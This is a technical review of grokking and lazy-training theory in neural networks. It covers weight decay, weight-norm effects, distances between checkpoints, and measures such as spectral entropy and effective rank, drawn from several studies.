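Lee and colleagues were more optimistic, suggesting that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be in the linear regime. They trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using squared error, and its outputs and accuracy closely followed those of its linear approximation. The two results are compatible, because a sufficiently wide network with suitable settings can be lazy, and Chizat and colleagues claimed only that the networks that perform well are far from lazy.

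*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) measured the kernel during ordinary training and found that it changes rapidly at first, outperforming the initial kernel by a factor of three within three or four epochs. A kernel taken 15% to 45% of the way through training performs as well as the fully trained network. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that a linear method using the kernel from the end of training generalizes about as well as the network. So a fixed set of features can be good enough, but usually not the set the network has at initialization.

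### How far present networks are from lazy

By 2026, the common view was that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit (*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, 2026). This was puzzling for a while, because the theory predicted that networks with standard random initialization and a single learning rate would become lazy as they got wider. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate had to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep training stable at width n, and at that rate the hidden activations would stop changing.

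In practice, the best learning rates shrink more slowly, often closer to 1/√n, so a network 100 times wider needs a learning rate 10 times smaller rather than 100. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the loss. Most classifiers and language models use cross-entropy, which first converts the raw outputs to probabilities, so the raw outputs can grow very large without destabilizing training. Haas and colleagues proved that with learning rates proportional to 1/√n, the hidden layers after the first keep changing their activations even in the infinite-width limit. With squared error, learning rates this large destabilize training. Their experiments, on fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide and language models of up to 1.4 billion weights, largely matched these predictions.

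Cross-entropy also lacks the finite target that the laziness criterion assumes. A classifier can always lower its loss on correctly classified examples by becoming more confident, so its outputs keep growing. In a small experiment with a network 2,000 units wide, *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) found that the kernel kept moving away from its starting value during training. We can therefore infer little from the 2019 squared-error results about how today's language models train from scratch.

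Laziness can also affect parts of a network. A transformer adds the output of each block of layers to a running state, and designers of deep models often shrink these outputs to keep training stable. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, showed that dividing each output by the square root of the depth makes every block closer to linear in its own weights as the network gets deeper. Dividing by the depth avoids this. In models with about 1.5 billion weights and 179 layers, the square-root version needed about 24% more computation than a common baseline, while the version that divides by depth needed 34% less. But the team had tuned the settings on two-layer models, and those settings carried over better to the version that divides by depth, so laziness may explain only part of the difference.

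A network can leave its initial features early and still behave almost linearly later. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training inputs over 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs and hardly at all after about epoch 200. Ten inputs is a small sample, and *Deep learning versus kernel learning* found that the kernel kept changing at a steady rate after its early jump. In some theories of grokking, which *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reviews, the network instead departs from lazy training late in the run.

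The linear reading of the nearby-solutions claim therefore mostly fails for training from scratch. It may hold better for fine-tuning, where Simon and colleagues cite evidence of nearly linear behavior, but the fixed features in that case were learned during pretraining.

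## Theories of grokking in which weights and function move at different times

Some theories explain grokking as a late exit from the lazy regime. In these theories, the network first fits its training examples using its starting features, which predict new examples badly, and learns better features much later. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves an extreme version, in which the weights travel nearly all of their distance before the network becomes a different kind of classifier.

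### Why shrinking every weight leaves the classifier unchanged

The result applies to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

f(x; cθ) = c^L · f(x; θ).

In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies every output by c^L, because each layer contributes one factor of c and max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). Halving every weight in a two-layer network therefore divides every output by four. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" were 8 and 4, they become 2 and 1. The network still answers "cat", but its probability for "cat" drops from 98% to 73%. However far the weights shrink by a common factor, the share of inputs on which the old and new networks give different answers is zero.

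An earlier explanation of grokking held that networks generalize once their weight norm enters a narrow "Goldilocks zone". Lyu and colleagues point out that a homogeneous network can represent exactly the same classifiers at every norm, so the norm can matter only through its effect on training.

### From a kernel classifier to a maximum-margin one

Lyu and colleagues initialize the weights at αθ̄, where θ̄ is a fixed vector and α is a large scale factor. They choose θ̄ so that the output starts at zero. With infinitely small steps, weight decay of strength λ alone would shrink the weights in proportion to e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

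They proved that until just before the time

T = (1/λ) · log α,

the weights stay close to α·e^(−λt)·θ̄. So the norm collapses while the direction barely changes. Let s = α·e^(−λt) be the current scale and δ = θ/s − θ̄ the small change in direction. Since the output at θ̄ is zero, homogeneity and the linear approximation give

f(x; θ) = s^L · f(x; θ̄ + δ) ≈ s^L · ∇f(x; θ̄)·δ.

While s is large, a tiny δ is enough to fit the training data. The derivatives ∇f(x; θ̄) then serve as fixed features, as in ordinary lazy training, so the network is a kernel classifier. Training approaches the largest-margin classifier that these features allow, which is the one whose closest training example is as far as possible from the decision boundary.

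Standard proofs for the lazy regime assume that the weights hardly move, so they don't cover training in which weight decay shrinks the weights substantially. Lyu and colleagues handled this by multiplying the weights by e^(λt)/α before measuring how far they had moved, where λ is the weight decay strength and α is the scale of the initial weights.

As s shrinks, δ has to grow to keep the outputs large enough. Once s is down to about 1, the change in direction is as large as θ̄ and the linear approximation breaks down. Soon after T, the weights come close to the direction of a solution to a different problem, that of finding the shortest weight vector that puts every training example on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. The solution is also a maximum-margin classifier, but the maximum is now over every function the network can compute, rather than over combinations of its starting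 features.

The theorem applies to the kernel classifier at any time up to (1 − c)·T and to the new classifier at some time between T and (1 + c)·T, where c can be arbitrarily small. The transition therefore looks sudden compared with the long wait before it. A parallel result holds for squared error, where the late solution is the smallest set of weights that fits the data exactly.

"Solution" is slightly too strong in both cases, because Lyu and colleagues proved only that the late weights satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum (the KKT conditions), which a local optimum also satisfies. The theorem therefore does not contradict the path reading of the nearby-solutions claim, since training follows the gradient throughout and may well stop at a local optimum.

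### A worked illustration

For a two-layer network (L = 2) with α = 100, λ = 0.0001 and a θ̄ of length 1, the critical time T is about 46,100. The last column of the table shows how large δ must be to raise an output by 1, assuming the output changes at rate 1 in that direction at θ̄.

| Share of critical time | Time | Weight norm | δ needed to raise an output by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0.0001 |
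| 50% | 23,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 41,400 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 46,100 | 1 | 1 |

By 90% of the critical time, the norm has fallen about 98%, from 100 to about 1.6, but according to the theorem the network is still the same kind of classifier. The classifier then changes completely while the weights stay within a comparatively tiny region.

These numbers illustrate a limit theorem and do not predict a real run. The theorem holds as α goes to infinity (with λ shrinking as a power of α), and an α of 100 seems too small for the 90% row. The δ there is 0.4, a large enough change in direction that a real network would probably have begun to change its features. For δ to be only 0.01 at that point, α would have to be about 10 billion. The theorem is a safer guide to the 50% row, where the norm has already fallen tenfold but a 1% change in direction is enough to fit the data.

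The nearby-solutions claim can mean that the weights stay near the initialization, or that a linear approximation of the network can produce the learned classifier. In the lazy regime, both are usually true. In this illustration, the first is false, because the weights end the early phase almost as far from the initialization as the zero vector is. A version of the second still holds, because the linear approximation at θ̄ can produce the classifier.

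### Grokking and misgrokking in experiments

Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 97, using 40% of the possible pairs. They used plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay λ of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, but test accuracy stayed close to chance until it suddenly rose to 100% at around ten million steps. At this learning rate, ten million steps are 20,000 units of time, or 2/λ, which matches the theory's order of magnitude.

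Larger initial weights delayed the transition. Stronger weight decay brought it forward, until the decay was so strong that the network couldn't fit even its training data. With no weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as training time grew from 10^100 to 10^10,000. Reaching such times required raising the learning rate as the loss fell.

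A second experiment shows more clearly why the early solution fails. The task was to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The model was UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are square matrices that both start at 10 times the identity. Near this starting point, each weight affects only one entry of the table and its mirror image, so fitting the known entries leaves the rest at zero. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but the error on the others dropped only after about a million. The formula (1/λ)·log α gives about 230,000 steps here, which is within an order of magnitude of the observed number.

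The late solution can generalize worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues also studied a linear classifier in which the coefficient of each input is a difference of two squared weights, u² − v². Training favors classifiers that spread their coefficients over many inputs in the early phase, and ones that use only a few in the late phase. When 3 out of 100,000 inputs determined the label, 256 examples were enough for the classifier to grok. When the label instead depended on a random combination of all the inputs, with a wide gap between the two classes, the classifier reached 100% test accuracy early on and later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. They call this "misgrokking". The drop didn't show in training accuracy, since the classifier had fitted its training set long before.

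### Grokking while the norm rises

In Lyu and colleagues' main result, the weight norm falls as the network leaves the lazy regime, so it is hard to tell which change matters for grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues separated the two in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) by finding networks that grok while their weight norm rises.

The main example Kumar and colleagues use is a regression problem in which the target is half the square of a single hidden linear combination of D inputs, y = ½(β·x)². A wide network with one hidden layer starts with features that suit linear functions much better than quadratic ones. It needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target if those features stay fixed, but only on the order of D if they can adapt. Kumar and colleagues chose a number in between and trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay.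 The network first moved toward a linear fit to the training examples, which made its test error worse. Later its weights turned toward β and the test error fell. The weight norm increased over the run.

This happens only with an intermediate amount of data. With 50 examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test errors fell together.

They found the same pattern in addition modulo 23, using a network with 100 hidden units trained with squared error on 90% of the pairs. They again used no weight decay, and the weight norm again rose as the network grokked.

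Kumar and colleagues could also create or remove the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. Raising this output scale makes training lazier, and on the regression problem it lengthened the delay. Lowering it enough removed the delay. Other researchers had made a classifier of handwritten digits grok by starting from large weights. Kumar and colleagues removed the delay there by lowering the output scale without changing the starting norm. This suggests that large starting weights cause grokking because they make the network lazy, rather than because good solutions have small norms.

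In this account, weight decay is one of several things that can push a network out of the lazy regime. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, increasing the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and increasing the output scale from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. But in the same experiments, with weight decay and AdamW, the transformer departed from its linear approximation early in training and still grokked much later. Kumar and colleagues conclude that leaving the lazy regime is a sufficient but not a necessary mechanism for delayed feature learning.

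### Drift among solutions that fit the training data

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) explain the delay without assuming that the network is lazy or homogeneous. A large network usually has a continuous set of weights with zero training error. Plain gradient descent would stop on reaching this set, but weight decay keeps the weights moving within it.

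They consider training with infinitely small steps,

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss, and proved what happens as λ goes to zero. At first, weight decay is too weak to matter, and the weights follow ordinary gradient descent to a point in the set. Then, over times of order 1/λ, they drift within it. The loss pulls them back whenever they start to leave, so only the part of the weight decay that points along the set has any effect. The weights move in whichever of the permitted directions shortens them fastest.

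*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves a similar result and illustrates it with a model small enough to follow by hand. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with weights (−1, 1), and has to learn addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The table adds a second input, (3, 1), that is not in the training data.

| | Start | After the fast phase | After the slow phase |
|---|---|---|---|
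| Weights | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Weight norm | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Output for 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Output for 3 + 1 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

The fast phase takes about 10 steps and the slow one a few hundred. The weights move the same distance, 1.41, in each phase. For random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, the function distance is also the same in both. On the training example, though, the function distance is zero in the slow phase. The norm has the same value at the end as at the start, so it is a poor measure of these changes.

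This drift preserves the network's outputs only on the training data and can change them on new inputs, whereas the drift under weight decay in the two-weight network a·b·x left every output the same.

Boursier and colleagues show the same effect in a model that fills in missing entries of a matrix. They generated a random 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, revealed half its entries, and used a model that could represent matrices of rank up to 10. With weight decay of 0.001, the model reached a high-norm solution by about time 1 that fitted the revealed entries but got the hidden ones wrong. By about time 10,000, it had drifted to a solution that still fitted the revealed entries, had only three significant singular values, and matched the original matrix.

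The theorem does not cover test error. Boursier and colleagues rely on the observation that smaller weights often go with better predictions, but misgrokking shows that this correlation can fail.

They also write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay, which seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues' example. The two claims are probably about different stages of training. Once the squared error on the training set is exactly zero, its gradient is zero too, and without weight decay or noise the weights stop changing. Kumar and colleagues' network had a low training error, but not zero, so a gradient remained to drive the late change.

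Noise can take the place of weight decay. Lyu and colleagues describe a result for a simple two-layer network trained with random noise added to the labels at every step. With a small learning rate η, the network first settles on a solution that fits the training data but generalizes badly. Over a number of steps proportional to 1/η², the noise then moves the network along the set of solutions with zero training error, and its error on new data eventually goes to zero.

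### Does a falling norm explain grokking?

The norm-based explanation has two main forms. In the Goldilocks version, the network generalizes when weight decay brings its weight norm into the right range. In the other, Varma and colleagues propose that the network contains both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, and that weight decay gradually shifts the network toward the generalizing circuit because that circuit can produce the same outputs with smaller weights.

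Grokking does not require a falling weight norm. Besides Kumar and colleagues' examples, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm rose continuously. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes grokking on three common datasets without any regularization. This became possible when softmax, which turns raw outputs into probabilities, was replaced with a version that avoids numerical errors when the outputs become very large.

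Whether the norm still affects the timing is a separate question, best tested by holding the norm fixed. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first let small two-layer networks train freely on modular addition. For a given modulus and weight decay, the networks grokked at nearly the same norm each time, which looks like good evidence for a threshold. The researchers then repeated the training with the norm held at a chosen value by rescaling the weights after every step. The table gives their results for addition modulo 59 at a learning rate of 0.001.

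| Held norm | Relative to the norm at grokking in free training | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so there was no threshold. But the delay grew roughly exponentially with the norm, leveling off somewhat at the top of the range. An experimenter who stopped after 20,000 steps would have concluded that a norm of 71 prevents grokking. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterward, had little effect because training soon brought the norm back to its usual course.

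In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) attributed grokking to the effective learning rate. For optimizers like Adam, this is the learning rate divided by the weight norm, because a step of a given length turns a short weight vector further than a long one. They trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 117 and periodically rescaled its weights to keep the norm roughly constant. It generalized quickly and reliably, while networks whose norm could vary did so only with strong weight decay. In a related set-up, raising the learning rate to 0.01, but not to 0.001, could set off grokking even after several hundred thousand steps.

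Truong and colleagues' data suggest that the effective learning rate can't be the whole explanation and that the norm has its own effect on the delay, at least in these networks. Going from the lowest to the highest norm in the table lowers the effective learning rate by a factor of only about 1.5 but makes the delay 19 times as long. Raising the learning rate itself eightfold at a fixed norm shortened the delay by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

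That effect is not enough to produce generalization. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) adds a term to the loss that encodes the task's correct structure. This raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, but the fastest run generalized 2.75 times sooner than the same network without the term, while other runs stalled. When ordinary training followed the same sequence of norms without the extra term, none of 15 runs generalized. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also uses runs with matched norms, and concludes that a change in the network's internal representations is the more immediate signal that generalization is coming.

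The evidence fits best with a limited role for the weight norm. In networks where the norm sets the scale of the output, features change more slowly when the norm is large, and weight decay speeds them up by reducing it. Predictions on new inputs change because the features change, which can happen while the norm is falling, fixed or rising.

### How far the proofs carry

The theorems apply to idealized networks. Lyu and colleagues assume a smooth homogeneous network, which rules out the ReLU network in their own modular addition experiment, although they expect the proof could be extended. Their late-phase result guarantees that the weights come close to a maximum-margin direction at some moment in the window after T, but not that they stay close. Boursier and colleagues describe where training ends up, but only for smooth losses whose zero-error solutions form a well-behaved surface. They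 also assume that the weights stay bounded without weight decay, which excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because the weights of those classifiers keep growing.

Some of the behavior also appears in settings that the theory's assumptions don't cover. Boursier and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a simple curve. The network fitted the points almost immediately with a jagged function. By a training time of about 100,000, it had drifted to a much simpler function close to that curve.

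Layer normalization is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to language models. It rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, so the overall size of the weights that feed into it hardly affects the output. When Truong and colleagues added it to a one-layer attention model, the total norm at grokking was no longer consistent from run to run, but the norm of the last weight matrix, which comes after the final normalization, still was. Holding that matrix's norm above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. In the same model without layer normalization, holding the total norm 15% above its usual value made the delay 11 times as long.

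For such a network, a large change in total norm is therefore even weaker evidence about the function than it is in Lyu and colleagues' theorem, where shrinking weights at least bring the transition closer. The delay may also be rarer in large models. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because the training error then tracks the test error. Pretraining, where a model sees most text only once or a few times, is closer to that case than to training on a small table of sums thousands of times.

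## Distances measured between checkpoints and between runs in grokking

In theory, a grokking network can cover most of its weight distance while its predictions stay the same, then change nearly all its predictions on new inputs as its weights move a little further. Few experiments on real grokking runs report both how far the weights move and how much the predictions change. In *Grokfast*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) compared the weights at three points in a run: the initialization, a checkpoint where the network had memorized its training examples, and one where it had generalized.

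Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with about 423,000 weights on multiplication modulo 97, once with the ordinary Adam optimizer and once with a version modified to speed up grokking. The modified version keeps a running average of past gradients, multiplies it by a constant and adds it to the current gradient before each step. This amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, which they link to generalization. Held-out accuracy reached 95% after 910 steps with the modified version and after 39,890 with ordinary Adam.

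The table gives the distances in the paper's own units, averaged over five runs.

| From | To | Ordinary Adam | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Memorization (step 500) | 0.97 | 7.7 |
| Memorization | Generalization | 563.7 | 15.3 |
| Initialization | Generalization | 570.7 | 35.8 |

Both versions ended with similar accuracy and loss. At face value, ordinary training moved the weights about 580 times as far after memorization as before it, and left them 16 times as far from the initialization as the modified training did.

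### Why these cannot be plain distances

The paper labels these figures as Euclidean distances, but they violate the triangle inequality. The straight-line distance from the initialization to the final weights can't be longer than a route through a third point. With the modified optimizer, the two legs add up to 23.0, while the direct distance is 35.8. The figures for ordinary Adam violate the inequality by a smaller margin, with legs that add up to 564.7 and a direct distance of 570.7. Averaging over runs can't explain this, because if the inequality holds in each run, it also holds for the averages.

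The figures do fit squared distances. Taking square roots gives:

| | Ordinary Adam | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization to memorization | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Memorization to generalization | 23.7 | 3.9 |
| Sum of the two legs | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Initialization to generalization | 23.9 | 6.0 |

The direct distance is now shorter than the sum of the legs in both columns. A mean squared difference per weight, which is common in machine-learning code, would fit equally well, since dividing by the number of weights only changes the units. If the reported values are squared, the sixteenfold gap between the optimizers becomes a fourfold gap in distance, and the ratio of 580 becomes about 24. The instructions published with the code include commands for the accuracy experiments but none for the distances, so they don't show which quantity was computed.

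If the figures are squared distances, they also give a rough idea of direction. When two legs meet at a right angle, their squared lengths add up to the squared distance from start to end. For ordinary Adam they nearly do, which puts the second leg at about 83° to the first. With the modified optimizer, the angle is about 54°. Two random directions among 423,000 weights would be almost exactly perpendicular, so the modified runs kept much of their early direction while they generalized.

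The smallest figure is the least reliable. Lee and colleagues report it as 0.97 with a standard deviation of 2.2 over the five runs. Because this quantity can't be negative, a spread that large is possible only if one run accounts for nearly all of the total and the other four hardly moved. That is hard to believe, because all five networks had memorized their training pairs, so the reported mean or standard deviation may be wrong. The ratio of 24 could be well off, but the fourfold gap doesn't use this figure.

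### Differences between the two sets of runs

The difference in weight decay may also contribute to the fourfold gap. The published commands set weight decay to 0.005 or 0.01 for the modified optimizer, depending on the version, and use none for the baseline. *A simple method for accelerating grokking*, a LessWrong post, reports that a baseline with weight decay grokked in about 2,000 steps. If the two set-ups are comparable, the modified optimizer is about twice as fast as that baseline, rather than 44 times as fast.

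The lack of weight decay probably affects the distances too, because without it the weights can keep growing under cross-entropy even after the network gets every answer right. Lee and colleagues also took the final weights of the ordinary runs at step 300,000, long after held-out accuracy had passed 95%, so some of the 23.7 comes from movement after the network had mostly generalized. The transformer uses layer normalization, so growth in many of its weights would hardly affect its outputs.

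Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained small networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97. The networks generalized at around step 12,600 and had 100% test accuracy by step 20,000. In three of them, the norm of the first layer then rose from 726 at step 20,000 to 1,040 at step 100,000. Weights must move at least as far as their norm changes, so the layer moved at least 314, or 43% of its norm at step 20,000.

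The late movement depended mostly on a small constant in AdamW. The optimizer divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus this constant, which prevents division by zero. By this stage the gradients were so small that the constant determined the step size. Mehendale and Chopra continued training the same three networks with different constants. The norm rose to 1,040 with the original value of 10⁻⁸, rose to 1,582 with 10⁻⁹, and fell to 658 with 10⁻⁶.

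The Grokfast comparison still supports the narrower conclusion that a solution about as good as the one ordinary training found lay roughly four times closer to the initialization. This holds whatever the reason that only the modified runs ended there. So we can't infer from the weight distance of a finished run how far a network has to move to generalize, and ordinary training did not reach the nearest good solution even though it took small steps.

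### The same two checkpoints, compared by function

Lee and colleagues didn't report function distances, but for arithmetic tasks one can calculate the disagreement between checkpoints from their accuracies. If the later network gets every pair right, the two disagree on exactly the pairs the earlier one got wrong.

575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public collection of checkpoints, gives exact dataset sizes for two runs. In the smaller run, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 53 from 1,404 of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers. It passed 99% accuracy on the training pairs at epoch 93, but didn't pass 90% on the other 1,405 until epoch 1,637.

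The checkpoint at epoch 93 and a later one that gets every pair right disagree on at most 14 of the 1,404 training pairs. On the held-out pairs, the earlier network is at chance level and gets about 27 right, so the two disagree on about 1,378. The table also includes the larger run, which trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113.

| Inputs | Disagreement, modulo 53 | Disagreement, modulo 113 |
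|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | under 1% | under 1% |
| All pairs | about 49% | about 69% |
| Held-out pairs | 98% | 99% |

The figure for all pairs is close to h·(1 − 1/p), where h is the share of pairs held out and p is the modulus. It differs between the two runs mainly because one holds out half of its pairs and the other 70%. Training on more pairs makes the same transition look smaller on this measure.

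Between initialization and memorization, nearly every prediction on the training pairs changes from a guess to the right answer. On held-out pairs, accuracy stays near chance, but the predictions can still change, since an untrained network and a memorizing one can give different wrong answers to 20 + 40. Two unrelated sets of guesses among 53 answers disagree on about 98% of pairs, as much as the memorizing network and the final one do.

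In the ordinary Grokfast runs, the weights moved perhaps 24 times as far after memorization as before it. Nearly all the change in predictions on training pairs came before memorization. On held-out pairs, the predictions may have changed about as much before memorization as after it. The nearby-solutions claim, read as a claim about outputs and measured from the memorizing checkpoint, is therefore true on training pairs but false on held-out pairs.

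### Weight paths that mostly follow one direction

The distance between two checkpoints doesn't show the path training took between them. Yongzhong Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) traced that path in transformers with about 290,000 weights. Xu trained the networks on six operations modulo 97, using half of the possible pairs for each. With weight decay, the networks grokked four of the operations, including addition and multiplication, but never grokked the other two, which were more complicated.

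Xu saved the attention matrices every 100 steps and applied principal component analysis to each matrix's path. This method ranks directions by how much the saved weights vary along them. In the grokking runs, the first direction accounted for 68–83% of the variance.

Even a random walk appears to favor one direction. In a space of very many dimensions, the variances of a long random walk's principal components are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the total. Xu compared the runs with simulated random walks and found that the runs' shares were 5 to 20 standard deviations higher. The paths are therefore straighter than random walks, but by a smaller margin than "68–83%" suggests.

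A straight path does not indicate grokking either. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), Xu trained similar networks on two or three operations at once, and the share of the first direction fell to 55–77% with two and 49–65% with three. Networks trained on three operations without weight decay never generalized, yet their first direction had a share of 70–80%, against 50–55% in comparable runs that grokked.

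In the single-task study, Xu also tested how much the dominant directions matter for generalization. In one version of training, Xu kept only the gradient's components along 16 dominant directions, two for each attention matrix, from step 500 onward. None of the 12 runs grokked. But all 16 directions lie in the attention matrices, so this also froze the rest of the network, which may be enough to explain the failure. Keeping only 16 random directions also prevented grokking.

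When Xu shrank the components of movement outside the dominant directions by 75% instead of removing them, the networks still grokked, but 600 to 800 steps later. Doing the same with random directions in place of the dominant ones changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps. Favoring the directions in which the weights already moved most therefore slowed generalization, so the share of movement along a direction is a poor guide to how much that direction matters for what the network learns.

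One of Xu's measures did change before accuracy. Xu took two gradient steps on different batches of data, first in one order and then, starting again from the same weights, in the other, and measured how far apart the resulting weights were. In all 12 grokking runs, this gap began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before held-out accuracy reached 90%. The gap also grew, though less, in networks that never generalized. Pushing the weights along the directions of the gap did not make grokking happen sooner.

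The multi-task networks also show that a small weight distance can have a large effect on performance. Movement along 4 to 8 directions from the initialization was enough to describe a finished network, but scaling all its weights up or down by 5%, a relative weight distance of 0.05 and an angle of zero, destroyed its performance. The effect of rescaling depends heavily on the architecture, since halving every weight in the homogeneous networks of Lyu and colleagues' theorem leaves every answer the same.

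### Checkpoints with equal norms

The weight norm is easier to record than a distance between checkpoints, and many studies of grokking use it to describe a network's position in weight space. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* directly tests how much the norm reveals about the network's function. The test used ten runs of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with 1,881 training pairs, and recorded the norm and accuracy every 200 steps.

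Checkpoints with nearly identical norms had very different held-out accuracies. The accurate ones clustered at high norms, while the inaccurate ones appeared at every norm. An intervention during training gave the same result over whole runs. It mixed a little of one example's internal representation into another's and rescaled the weights to match the norm of ordinary training throughout. The ordinary runs grokked at step 14,360 on average, and 28 of the 30 altered runs grokked at step 22,664 on average. For thousands of steps, therefore, one network could have grokked while another with the same norm had not.

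These results show that the norm is a poor guide to the function, but not that weight distance is. The norm measures only distance from zero, so two weight vectors of length 50 can be anywhere from 0 to 100 apart. Checkpoints with equal norms and different accuracies may well have been far apart in weights.

The study's preferred measure describes the activations just before the output layer. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of these activations along their principal directions, and let pₖ be the share of the total that belongs to direction k. The normalized spectral entropy is

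H = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log d.

This measure is 1 when all directions vary equally and 0 when only one varies. In the ten runs, it fell from about 0.78 at initialization to about 0.61 when the networks grokked. With 128 dimensions, this is like going from 44 equally varying directions to 19.

The entropy also predicted the time left until grokking better than the norm did. Its distance from the threshold explained about 51% of the variation, and the norm explained 7%. The 1,436 checkpoints in the comparison came from only ten runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,436 separate runs would. The paper also gives a correlation of −0.248 between norm and entropy, with a 95% interval from −0.049 to 0.050. The interval doesn't contain the estimate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

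Entropy, which describes how activations vary, doesn't measure function either. It fell in the same way in a simpler network without attention, but that network never generalized. A fall in entropy can therefore accompany a change in a network's answers, but doesn't guarantee one.

### Counting the directions that matter

Mehendale and Chopra studied the shape of the weight matrices, and their results show how a measure based on accuracy can be misleading. They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, and 29 of 30 runs grokked. Every network had memorized its training pairs by step 250, but test accuracy reached 95% anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000.

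The main measure was effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix uses from how evenly its strength is spread over them. In networks that grokked, the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the transformer's hidden layer fell by about 60% between step 4,000 and the end of training. It fell by 15–23% in seven networks that memorized without grokking. The steepest fall came about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether accuracy reached that level early or late.

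So most of the visible change in function came before the shape of the weights changed most steeply. Limiting the rank in advance did not make grokking happen earlier, and Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the fall in rank is a sign of grokking rather than its cause.

Effective rank doesn't show which directions the function depends on. To find out, they deleted all but the strongest k directions of a matrix and ran the network again. They looked for the smallest k that passed one of two tests. The first required the network to keep 99% of its test accuracy. The second required its outputs on test pairs to change by no more than 10% of their overall length, which is a limit on relative L2 function distance.

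In the transformers, the number of directions needed to pass the output test fell during grokking. About 3,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, each matrix needed between 27 and 53 directions. At the end, each needed between 8 and 13. Most of the drop happened while accuracy was rising.

The networks with one hidden layer, which Mehendale and Chopra trained with squared error, gave a different result.

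| First layer of the simpler network | Around the start of generalization | Step 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions needed to keep accuracy | 110 of 128 | 65 of 128 |
| Directions needed to keep outputs | 122 of 128 | 122 of 128 |
| Median lead of the right answer | 0.105 | 0.470 |

The accuracy test suggested that the solution had shrunk to about half of the available directions, but the output test showed that the function depended on as many directions as before. The results differ because the right answer's lead over the runner-up grew (last row). The outputs could then change more without changing any prediction, so deleting directions did less harm to accuracy.

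Disagreement has this weakness too, like accuracy, but the output test doesn't. The output test's 10% threshold is still a choice, and its result depends on the test pairs.

### Separate runs that agree after a rotation

Mehendale and Chopra also compared separate runs, using 15 of the simpler networks, all trained on addition from different random weights. The 60 strongest directions in the networks' first layers overlapped no more than random ones would, scoring 0.466 compared with 0.487 for random subspaces. The networks also relied most on different frequencies, meaning different periodic patterns in the two numbers being added.

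The networks' hidden activations were much more alike than their weights. When Mehendale and Chopra fed one network's hidden activations to another network's output layer, the answers were right 1.0% of the time, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 95.8% after they applied the rotation that best matched the two networks' activations on training pairs.

Even with thousands of adjustable numbers, a rotation couldn't raise an untrained network, a network trained on random labels, or one that had grokked multiplication instead of addition much above chance.

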